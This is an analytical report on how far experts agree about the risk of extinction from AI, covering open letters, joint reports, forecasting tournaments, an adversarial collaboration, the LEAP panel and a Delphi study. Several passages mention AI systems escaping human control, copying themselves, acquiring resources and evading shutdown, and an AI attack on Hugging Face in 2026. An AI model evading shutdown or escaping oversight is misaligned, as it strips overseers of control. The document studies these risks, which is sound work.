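| Research priorities, January 2015 | Research to make AI robust and beneficial | Priority, in its modest form | 11,251 | Founders of DeepMind, head of Facebook's AI laboratory |
| Call for a pause, March 2023 | At least six months without training more powerful systems | Policy | 31,810 | Heads of Stability AI and Conjecture |
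| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treating extinction from AI as a global priority | Priority, in its strong form | Over 300 at launch | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition until scientists agree that it is safe | Policy | 134,015 | None of those three among the notable names |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Tools for slowing AI research later, if necessary | Policy, limited to preparation | 1,324 | Head of Anthropic, chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta |

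Letters that demand more don't have fewer signatures, but the totals aren't directly comparable because the letters were open to different groups of people. The call for a prohibition has by far the most signatures because anyone could sign it and famous people promoted it, while only employees of AI companies could sign "Pacing the Frontier".

The signatories' names are more informative. Russell and Bengio signed all four texts that were open to academics. LeCun signed the 2015 letter, which was about research, but neither of the 2023 texts. The heads of the leading companies endorsed a warning about extinction that required nothing specific of them, and some of their most senior colleagues later endorsed preparations for a slowdown, but they were largely missing from the two texts that called for their work to stop. Musk is a partial exception, since he signed the call for a pause but launched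 his own AI company the same year.

This could mean that company leaders accept the claims about danger and priority but reject particular policies, which is a coherent position, or that they sign only when signing commits them to little. Either way, people with very different views of superintelligence have endorsed more research and preparation, but far fewer of those who build the most advanced systems have endorsed stopping.

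### Reports that experts write together

People who write a joint report can argue over its wording and record what they couldn't settle, while signatories of an open letter can only accept or refuse a finished text. The most ambitious example of a joint report is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in 2023. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how it works. Bengio led 96 experts on the first full edition, which appeared in early 2025, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The experts did not limit themselves to peer-reviewed research, and judged sources by their originality, influence and openness about methods and limitations.

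Its contributors disagreed with each other far more than the signatories of most letters do. Hinton and Russell took part, but so did Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider AI a normal technology, as well as Acemoglu and Dietterich. A joint statement about the danger from this group deserves more weight than one from people who already agreed.

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes a broad consensus that the general-purpose AI of the time lacked the abilities to escape human control. Some experts thought it implausible that later systems would do so within several years, some thought it likely, and some gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the harm could be so great. The second edition, published in February 2026, concluded that AI still lacked the necessary abilities but was improving at relevant skills, such as working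 without supervision, and that experts still disagreed about the likelihood of losing control. Both editions came out before the attack on Hugging Face.

This is strong evidence against any claim that experts agree loss of control is likely, or that they agree it is fantasy. But neither edition gives the share of experts who hold each view, so readers need surveys to find out whether those who call the risk implausible are a twentieth of the field or half of it.

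Experts have found it easier to agree on what to study. In April 2025 researchers met in Singapore, and the next month more than 100 contributors from 11 countries published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. They came from rival companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from universities in the United States and China. Their priorities fall into three areas: measuring risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. The last includes research on very powerful AI that might resist control.

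The contributors did not have to agree on how likely such resistance was, because someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% can both want better ways to detect it. Their agreement supports the modest form of the priority claim. It is more detailed than the 2015 letter and comes from people in competing companies and countries. But they had all accepted an invitation to a meeting about AI safety, so researchers who consider the subject a waste of time probably stayed away.

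A joint paper such as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* is better evidence of agreement than signatures on an open letter, because co-authors normally have to accept the whole argument. But co-authors choose one another, so they may not represent the field. Bommasani cites the paper among several steps towards agreement within "smaller coalitions of experts", which can't replace a process open to the whole field.

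### A climate panel for AI?

Bommasani, who helped to write the International AI Safety Report, thinks nobody is responsible for working out what AI researchers as a whole agree on. The report summarises the evidence that many people produce, but it does not do this. He proposes that the NeurIPS conference should. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, and he thinks both researchers and governments would respect its conclusions.

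His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a committee chooses among them for their knowledge and for a balance of countries, disciplines and institutions. The experts meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement through discussion, without voting. To express uncertainty, they use standard terms tied to numerical ranges of probability, so a word such as "likely" means the same thing throughout. They can also describe rival interpretations and attach dissenting comments. Governments then go through the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the evidence.

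Several of these rules would fix weaknesses in the texts about AI. If the International AI Safety Report had given a range of probabilities for "modest", readers would know whether it meant 1% or 20%. Published dissents would show who disagreed and why. Open nominations would make it harder for organisers to choose only people who share their views.

Bommasani answers two objections. Some researchers think a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and he replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on regulation. Others think the field is too divided to agree on anything, and he replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because climate scientists could settle many of their disputes with measurements, and nobody can yet measure a superintelligence.

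NeurIPS may also lack independence, because AI companies help to fund it and employ many of the people who attend. Bommasani believes that conflict-of-interest rules, like those the conference uses when reviewing papers, could manage this. They might work for technical questions but would be harder to apply to a proposal to halt the companies' main projects.

He reports a more serious criticism of the IPCC, which is that a panel that needs agreement tends to concentrate on expected outcomes, which its members can agree on, and to leave out or play down extreme ones. The superintelligence problem is largely about an extreme outcome, and Bommasani notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A panel on AI could therefore publish a cautious, unanimous report that left out the possibility its most worried members cared about.

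Perhaps for that reason, he suggests starting with narrower topics. One is which tests of AI models governments should trust. Another is how to decide which models a law should cover. A law could use the amount of computation used in training, for instance, but researchers disagree about whether that is a good guide to risk. Agreement on either topic would help regulators even if experts never agreed about the chance of a catastrophe.

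Bommasani also suggests that NeurIPS hold a debate on a disputed question and survey researchers before and after the conference. Unlike an open letter, the surveys would count the people who disagreed, and they could show whether hearing one another's reasons changed anyone's mind.

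## Do experts come to agree when they exchange reasons?

Bommasani's idea of surveying researchers before and after they hear one another's reasons has precedents. In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute twice brought people who feared AI together with people who mostly didn't, gave them weeks or months to argue, and recorded how their forecasts changed. The forecasts hardly moved in either project, even though the estimates of honest people with different information should move closer when they share what they know.

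### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI or other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams within their own group, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers later brought the two groups together. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the project. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts to supply knowledge and the superforecasters to supply skill at prediction, so that together they would converge on good forecasts.

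The organisers offered prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Rewarding accuracy was harder for long-range forecasts, because some outcomes won't be known until 2100. For dates after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who best predicted the others' answers scored highest. This method rewards participants for understanding the other side, but not for being right about the risk itself. For example, a participant who put the risk at 20% could score well by knowing that most superforecasters would put it below 1%.

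Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| What AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: more than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 people survive | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

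The experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction was eight times as high. In the written arguments, doubters said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and a machine would gain little by hunting them down. Worried participants listed possible methods, including engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, and argued that a machine might have to succeed only once.

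Four months of exchanging reasons changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since they would never be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between their near-term and long-term forecasts can also be explained without bias, because someone who expects the danger to come from superintelligence, and expects superintelligence in 2050, should predict little danger before then.

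Some participants blamed the format. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled many conversations that had changed people's minds, but wasn't sure any of them had happened in a comment thread. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the subject by the time it came. A third commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore good evidence that money and a shared website are not enough to produce agreement, but weaker evidence that no other method could.

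### Agreement about the next dollar

The tournament's organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different existential risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share.

This is surprising at first, because the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%). But they also thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%), and they probably thought work on AI was short of money. When the organisers asked how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on these risks, the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first and AI second in their final answer.

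These answers are some of the best evidence for the modest priority claim, because they come from people who put the chance of extinction from AI below half a per cent and had spent months hearing both sides. But participants could choose only among existential risks, so a superforecaster who gave AI the biggest share of that $10,000 might still have preferred to spend it on malaria.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that somebody would build AGI by 2070. Here AGI means AI cheap and capable enough to replace all human labour, or to change the world as much as that would.

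| Median chance of human extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs from the earlier table because it includes only people who answered this later survey. Without the assumption, the experts' figure was nine times the superforecasters'. With it, the ratio fell to six, and with another century added, to a little over two. Some of the dispute was therefore about timing. But disagreement about how soon AGI will arrive can't explain all of it, because a sixfold difference remained when both groups assumed the same AGI by the same date.

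### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments that AI is dangerous. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project.

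They recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

The sceptics read background material on the danger, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

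Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Their definition excludes a future in which billions of people live permanently under machine rule, but AI Impacts' questions about "disempowerment" include it.

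| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised them, but largely for reasons other than the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six said they had done so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from extinction to a takeover by AI, which the definition excluded.

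Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the project noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point about its own position, which was that human survival requires many things to go right.

This omission matters because the point reverses Carlsmith's calculation. In his version, six things must all happen before there is a catastrophe, so each added condition makes catastrophe less likely. Suppose instead that six things must all go right for humanity to survive, and that each has a 90% chance. Humanity's chance of survival is then only 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of disaster. Both calculations are valid, and which one a person uses depends on what they think will happen if nobody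 does anything special.

### Looking for the questions that divide two sides

The collaboration mainly aimed to find cruxes, which are smaller questions whose answers would change someone's mind about a bigger one. If a couple disagree about buying a house because one of them thinks the roof is rotten, the state of the roof is a crux, and they can have a builder inspect it instead of arguing. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted questions about AI that would have clear answers by 2030. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas, tried out 33 in ten-minute forecasts and studied four in more depth.

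To test a possible crux, a participant gives the probability that it will happen, her estimate of the risk if it does, and her estimate if it doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, a concerned person starts at 25%. She gives the crux a 20% chance, and would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. Her numbers are consistent, because

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

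The crux is informative for her, since one of the answers would cut her estimate by three-quarters.

But a question can matter to two people without bringing them closer on average. Suppose Anna puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and Ben puts it at 1%, a gap of 19 points. Both give a 50% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and evade shutdown by 2030. Anna would go to 30% if this happened and 10% if it did not, while Ben would go to 1.8% or 0.2%. The gap would then be 28.2 or 9.8 points, which still averages 19. The average gap stays the same for any question on which two people agree about the odds, as long as the same person remains more worried whatever the answer.

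Now suppose that Ben gives it only a 10% chance, and would go to 5.5% if it happened and 0.5% if it did not. The gap would be 24.5 points or 9.5 points. If we take 30% as the probability, midway between Anna's and Ben's, the expected gap is

0.30 × 24.5 + 0.70 × 9.5 = 14 points.

A question is a good crux only if it matters to the bigger dispute and the two sides expect different answers to it. The difference in expectations makes the question useful because at least one side is likely to be surprised by the answer.

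One of the best cruxes the participants found, which was close to Anna and Ben's, was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, while its absence would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

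That figure measures the effect of one question, so it doesn't show that evidence could settle only a twentieth of the dispute. Several questions together might do more, though probably less than the sum of their separate effects. If METR reported that an AI could evade shutdown, for instance, people would be less surprised to hear that another AI had sought power. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of demonstration that sceptics had asked for, although breaking into a company's systems is a long way from surviving without human help. Still, the events of this decade probably won't end the argument.

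The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by real systems. Near-term economic growth, which people often argue about, was not a strong crux for either group. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether people they respected would change their minds. Participants may have reasoned that those people would do so only after seeing important new evidence, or they may have wanted to agree with them.

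### Closer views over a thousand years

Despite the gap between their headline numbers, the two groups agreed about a lot. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

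Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale because of AI. The median estimate of the chance of at least one of these was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

A person can believe that the risk is 30% over a thousand years but very small this century. If the danger were the same every year, the risk by 2100 would be less than 3%. The concerned group put most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it much more evenly. This difference matters for the priority claim, because someone who thinks the danger is centuries away can argue for leaving it to later generations, who will know more about the machines.

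The closeness of 30% and 40% is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the broader set of outcomes includes futures in which people are miserable but alive, and the sceptics may have had mostly those in mind. When Rosenberg and colleagues kept the 2100 deadline but asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the sceptics' median was 1% and the other group's was 32%.

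In their forecasts, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many steps. One commenter on the institute's account suggested that anyone who predicts something unprecedented needs a long argument, because there is no past case to cite. Another replied that this probably explained the difference in trust, but that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade careful forecasters is strong evidence against it.

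The groups' medians differed more than a hundredfold, but the groups may have been close on the priority claim. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. Other sceptics may have disagreed, but these remarks show that people who give very low estimates do not always want to ignore the problem.

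### LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress

LEAP, which the same institute started in 2025, is a repeated survey rather than a debate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations who make forecasts every month. Computer scientists and people from AI companies each made up a little under a quarter of the panel, economists a fifth, and policy specialists about a third. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, and participants write down their reasons.

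In LEAP's ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in the tournament. It described two possible worlds. In the first, progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the second, progress is rapid and AI by then equals or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts:

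| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert's overall estimate depends on how likely she thinks each world is. If she accepted both figures for 2100 and thought the two worlds equally likely, with nothing in between, her overall estimate would be 6%.

Assuming slow progress, LEAP's experts gave 1% for 2050 and 2% for 2100, close to the 0.73% and 2.13% that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament. Assuming rapid progress, they gave 5% and 10%, close to the 5% and 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave. Differing expectations about the speed of progress probably don't fully explain the 2022 disagreement, because in the tournament's follow-up, superforecasters and experts who both assumed AGI by 2070 still differed sixfold on the probability of extinction. The similarity between the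 LEAP and tournament figures may be partly a coincidence, since they come from different groups of people.

The speed of progress does matter to individual experts, however. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a tenth of humanity died. The median expert attributed to AI about two-thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

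LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Here the superforecasters were more worried than the experts, giving it a median probability of 70% compared with the experts' 62%. The public gave it 35%. The superforecasters' answers resemble those they gave about Carlsmith's premises, where they thought misaligned AI fairly likely but doubted that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of control.

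### Three rounds with 272 experts

A Delphi study surveys experts anonymously over several rounds. The experts answer, give their reasons, see what others have said and may then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the repeated rounds let people discover when they have only understood a term differently. The method is meant to clear up those misunderstandings so that the substantive disagreements are visible.

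*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. They came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. For each of 24 risks, they estimated the probability of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

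The risk closest to the superintelligence problem was "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", such as deception, designing weapons and spreading copies of itself. On average, the experts gave it a 21.5% chance (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no new precautions. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the harm could come from misuse or accidents as well as from machines with the wrong goals, so only part of the 21.5% concerns the superintelligence problem.

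Comparing the spread of individual opinions in the first and last rounds would show whether the three rounds brought the experts closer together. The average doesn't show this, and neither does the confidence interval, which describes uncertainty about the average. The research team has put its data online, so others can make the comparison.

The probabilities may also be too high because the experts had to divide 100% among five levels of harm. Someone with no idea how bad the harm would be might give each level 20%, including the worst. The experts did not quite do this, since their average severity rating for this risk was 3.49 out of 5 and an equal split would give 3, but the format may still have raised their figure for the worst level.

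Adding up the other risks raises a second doubt. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be

1 − 0.90<sup>18</sup> ≈ 85%.

The categories overlap, because a single disaster such as an AI-designed virus could fall under several of them. But unless the overlap is very large, the panel's answers imply that a catastrophe by 2030 is more likely than not, which few of its members may have meant to claim. The paper describes the figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

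### What counts as a catastrophe

The Delphi study's top level of harm, "catastrophic", is also far broader than the word suggests. An outcome counts as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Carlsmith estimates that Hurricane Katrina alone did well over $100 billion of damage. The scale published by MIT FutureTech, which helped to run the study, puts "existential threat to humanity" in the same top category as a million deaths. An expert who expected a huge but recoverable financial loss and one who expected extinction would both have assigned probability to that category.

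The levels also leave a gap between "severe" financial harm, which ends at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" harm, which begins at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no obvious place. The paper acknowledges that different kinds of harm at the same level may not be equally bad, since a permanent dictatorship might be closer in badness to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The table arranges the estimates from these studies by how much harm an outcome must cause to count. All are medians except the Delphi study's, which is a mean.

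| Study | Harm that counts | Deaths needed | Deadline | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 50, or none | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
| Delphi study, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or social harm on a similar scale | 1 million, or none | 2030 | Experts 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities |
| LEAP, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | About 800 million | 2100 | Experts 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
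| Tournament, 2022 | The same | About 800 million | 2100 | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% |
| Collaboration, 2023 | Over 60% of humanity dies within five years | About 5 billion | 2100 | Concerned 32%, sceptics 1% |
| Collaboration, 2023 | Extinction or a million-year collapse | Nearly everyone, or an economic collapse | 2100 | Concerned 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | Nearly everyone | 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |

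The next row requires 800 times as many deaths as the Delphi study, and financial harm alone no longer qualifies, so no formula converts one estimate into the other. To get from 21.5% to a probability of extinction, we would need to know how much of the experts' probability was for financial or political harm, how much for a few million deaths, and how much for disasters from which nobody would recover. The study did not collect separate estimates for these.

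Superforecasters and experts also disagree more when the harm being forecast is larger. Their estimates were close for the smallest event in LEAP, but their 2022 estimates differed almost sixfold for the death of a tenth of humanity and eightfold for extinction. Someone could consistently accept both the Delphi panel's 21.5% chance that AI does at least $100 billion of damage before 2030 and the superforecasters' 0.38% chance that it kills everyone by 2100.

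## Can expert agreement be evidence about something that has never happened?

Even if every expert in these studies had put the chance of extinction at 5%, their agreement might not be a reason to believe it. People usually trust experts who have been right about similar questions before, or who have measured something relevant. No prediction about what a superintelligence would do has yet been tested, so agreement about it needs some other support.

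### What has to lie behind an agreement

The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, treats agreement among experts as a fact that needs explaining. Outsiders may believe the experts if the best explanation is that they know something, but shouldn't if fear or a shared prejudice explains the agreement just as well. Soviet biologists once agreed on Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation, but anyone who rejected it risked the Gulag.

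Miller thinks knowledge is the best explanation when an agreement meets three conditions, each of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

- The experts share standards of evidence and describe the subject in the same terms.
- Several different kinds of evidence all seem to support the view.
- The people who agree are socially diverse.

Researchers who worry about superintelligence often don't use terms in the same way, so two people who both put the chance of disaster at 10% may have different disasters in mind. Lack of diversity is less of a problem, since people from many countries, companies and universities have signed statements about the danger.

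But diverse people can also be wrong together. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Miller lists several unrelated reasons why the mistake lasted. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory that bacteria were to blame. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies earned more from years of antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall swallowed the bacteria, became infected and cured himself, and he later shared a Nobel prize for the work. No similar experiment can settle the argument about superintelligence.

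Other philosophers have proposed tests that an outsider can apply. Alvin Goldman suggested that a layperson choosing between rival experts should look at their arguments, their standing with other experts, their interests and their track records. He warned that a guru's thousand followers add no evidence if they simply repeat the guru's opinion. Peter Vickers treats a claim as safe from future revision only if at least 95% of the relevant scientists, in a large and diverse international community, are willing to call it a fact. No survey has found close to that level of agreement among AI researchers on the danger claim.

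### What climate scientists could measure

People who want governments to act on AI often point to climate science, where agreement became a reason for policy. The evidence in the two fields is very different. For *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), John Cook and colleagues read the abstracts of 11,944 papers on climate change or global warming published between 1991 and 2011.

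| Position on whether humans are causing global warming | Share of abstracts |
|---|---|
| None stated | 66.4% |
| Endorsed | 32.6% |
| Rejected | 0.7% |
| Uncertain | 0.3% |

Among the abstracts that took a position, 97.1% endorsed human causation. When the team asked authors to rate their own papers, the share with no position fell to 35.5%, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed human causation.

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes had earlier examined 928 abstracts for *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* and found none that disputed the consensus. She counts papers because anyone can express an opinion, but scientists have to get evidence past expert critics to publish a result. The evidence behind the papers includes thermometer records, tree rings, ice cores, boreholes and coral reefs, which all show warming. The theory has also passed tests that it could have failed. In 1980 the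 climatologist Suki Manabe predicted that warming would be strongest near the poles, because melting ice exposes darker ground and water that absorb more sunlight. By 2004 researchers had confirmed this in the Arctic.

A similar count of papers on superintelligence would find arguments, surveys and experiments on weaker systems, but no measurements of superintelligence itself. Silence would also be hard to interpret. Oreskes thinks many climate scientists don't state the consensus because they take it for granted. About half the papers in her sample dealt with the effects of climate change, and their authors evidently accepted that it was real. But if a paper on faster image recognition doesn't mention extinction, readers can't infer what its author thinks about it.

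Climate scientists agree on what is happening to the climate and why, but Oreskes notes that they still debate how fast it will change and in what ways. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are more fairly compared with those debated predictions, though they have no similar consensus to build on.

### How a thousand judges can be worth five

Members of the public have run a climate model thousands of times on their home computers, with slightly different assumptions, and almost every run showed warming. Oreskes points out that the runs could still all be wrong, because they are "variations on a theme". A mistake in the basic model would affect every run. Similarly, a thousand researchers who have learned about AI risk from the same few books might all repeat a mistake in those books.

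A formula shows how much this matters. Let *n* be the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that everyone makes the same error. If the judges are equally reliable, their average is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With 1,000 judges and *r* = 0.2, that is 1,000 ÷ 200.8, or about five.

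| Correlation between errors | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | 1,000 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

However many judges there are, they can never be worth more than 1/*r*. To see why, imagine that each person's error has two parts. One is typically 5 percentage points and is the same for everybody, perhaps because they have all read the same book. The other is typically 10 points and differs from person to person. The correlation is then

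5<sup>2</sup> / (5<sup>2</sup> + 10<sup>2</sup>) = 0.2.

Averaging 1,000 answers shrinks the individual part of the error to about 0.3 points but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the average will still typically be off by about 5 points.

These imaginary judges disagree a good deal, so wide disagreement in a survey doesn't show that people are thinking independently. Nobody can calculate *r* for forecasts of extinction, since that would require knowing the right answer. AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, which is plenty for estimating what such people think, but they may be worth only a handful of independent opinions as evidence of whether what they think is true.

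Experts' errors can become correlated before anyone has read an argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that many people go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, which makes it easy for them to believe that it might change the world for the worse. They add that a high risk estimate has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment, and that forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. Published estimates can also correlate errors, because later forecasters may start from the medians of the 2022 persuasion tournament and adjust only a little. If estimates converge over the next few years, imitation could explain some of the convergence.

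Sceptics share influences too, such as an academic culture that rewards criticism of bold claims about AI, so the opinions of a thousand sceptics could provide about as much evidence as five independent opinions.

### Interests on both sides

Experts sometimes agree in public because it suits them. In 1956 leading American geneticists signed a report on the biological effects of atomic radiation that concealed their major disagreements about safe doses. According to Miller, they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

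Several critics suspect that warnings about AI serve the companies that make it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, says in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* that these warnings help the leading laboratories recruit. Sceptics cited in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* note that Anthropic and OpenAI both expect to go public soon, and that making a product seem frightening also makes it seem powerful. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable on the subject.

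Companies have at least as much reason to reassure people. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that politicians have used researchers' warnings to call for hearings and pauses, just when the companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations. If anyone meant the warnings as marketing, it says, they were a "massive failure". But it adds that employees who speak out can gain book deals, podcast appearances and jobs with campaign groups, so their interests may differ from their employer's.

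People's wishes can distort their judgment even when they are being honest. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed for The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), suspects that some technology executives think their fortunes and bunkers make them safer than they are. That would lead them to accept too much risk.

These interests conflict, so their overall effect on the field is hard to predict. If company interests explained most of the concern, AI researchers in industry should be more worried than those in universities, but in AI Impacts' 2023 survey both groups gave a median of 5% on the direct extinction questions. An AI company's motives also can't prove that its warnings are false. Similarly, the abstract of a later edition of Oreskes's chapter, *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, acknowledges that even if critics of climate science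 have political or economic motives, this doesn't prove that the consensus is correct.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on forecasts of extinction, though not to forecasting it as an academic exercise. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject, and that a forecaster who wants to persuade a doubter needs past cases, a reliable theory or a proven record. They think nobody has any of these for extinction from AI.

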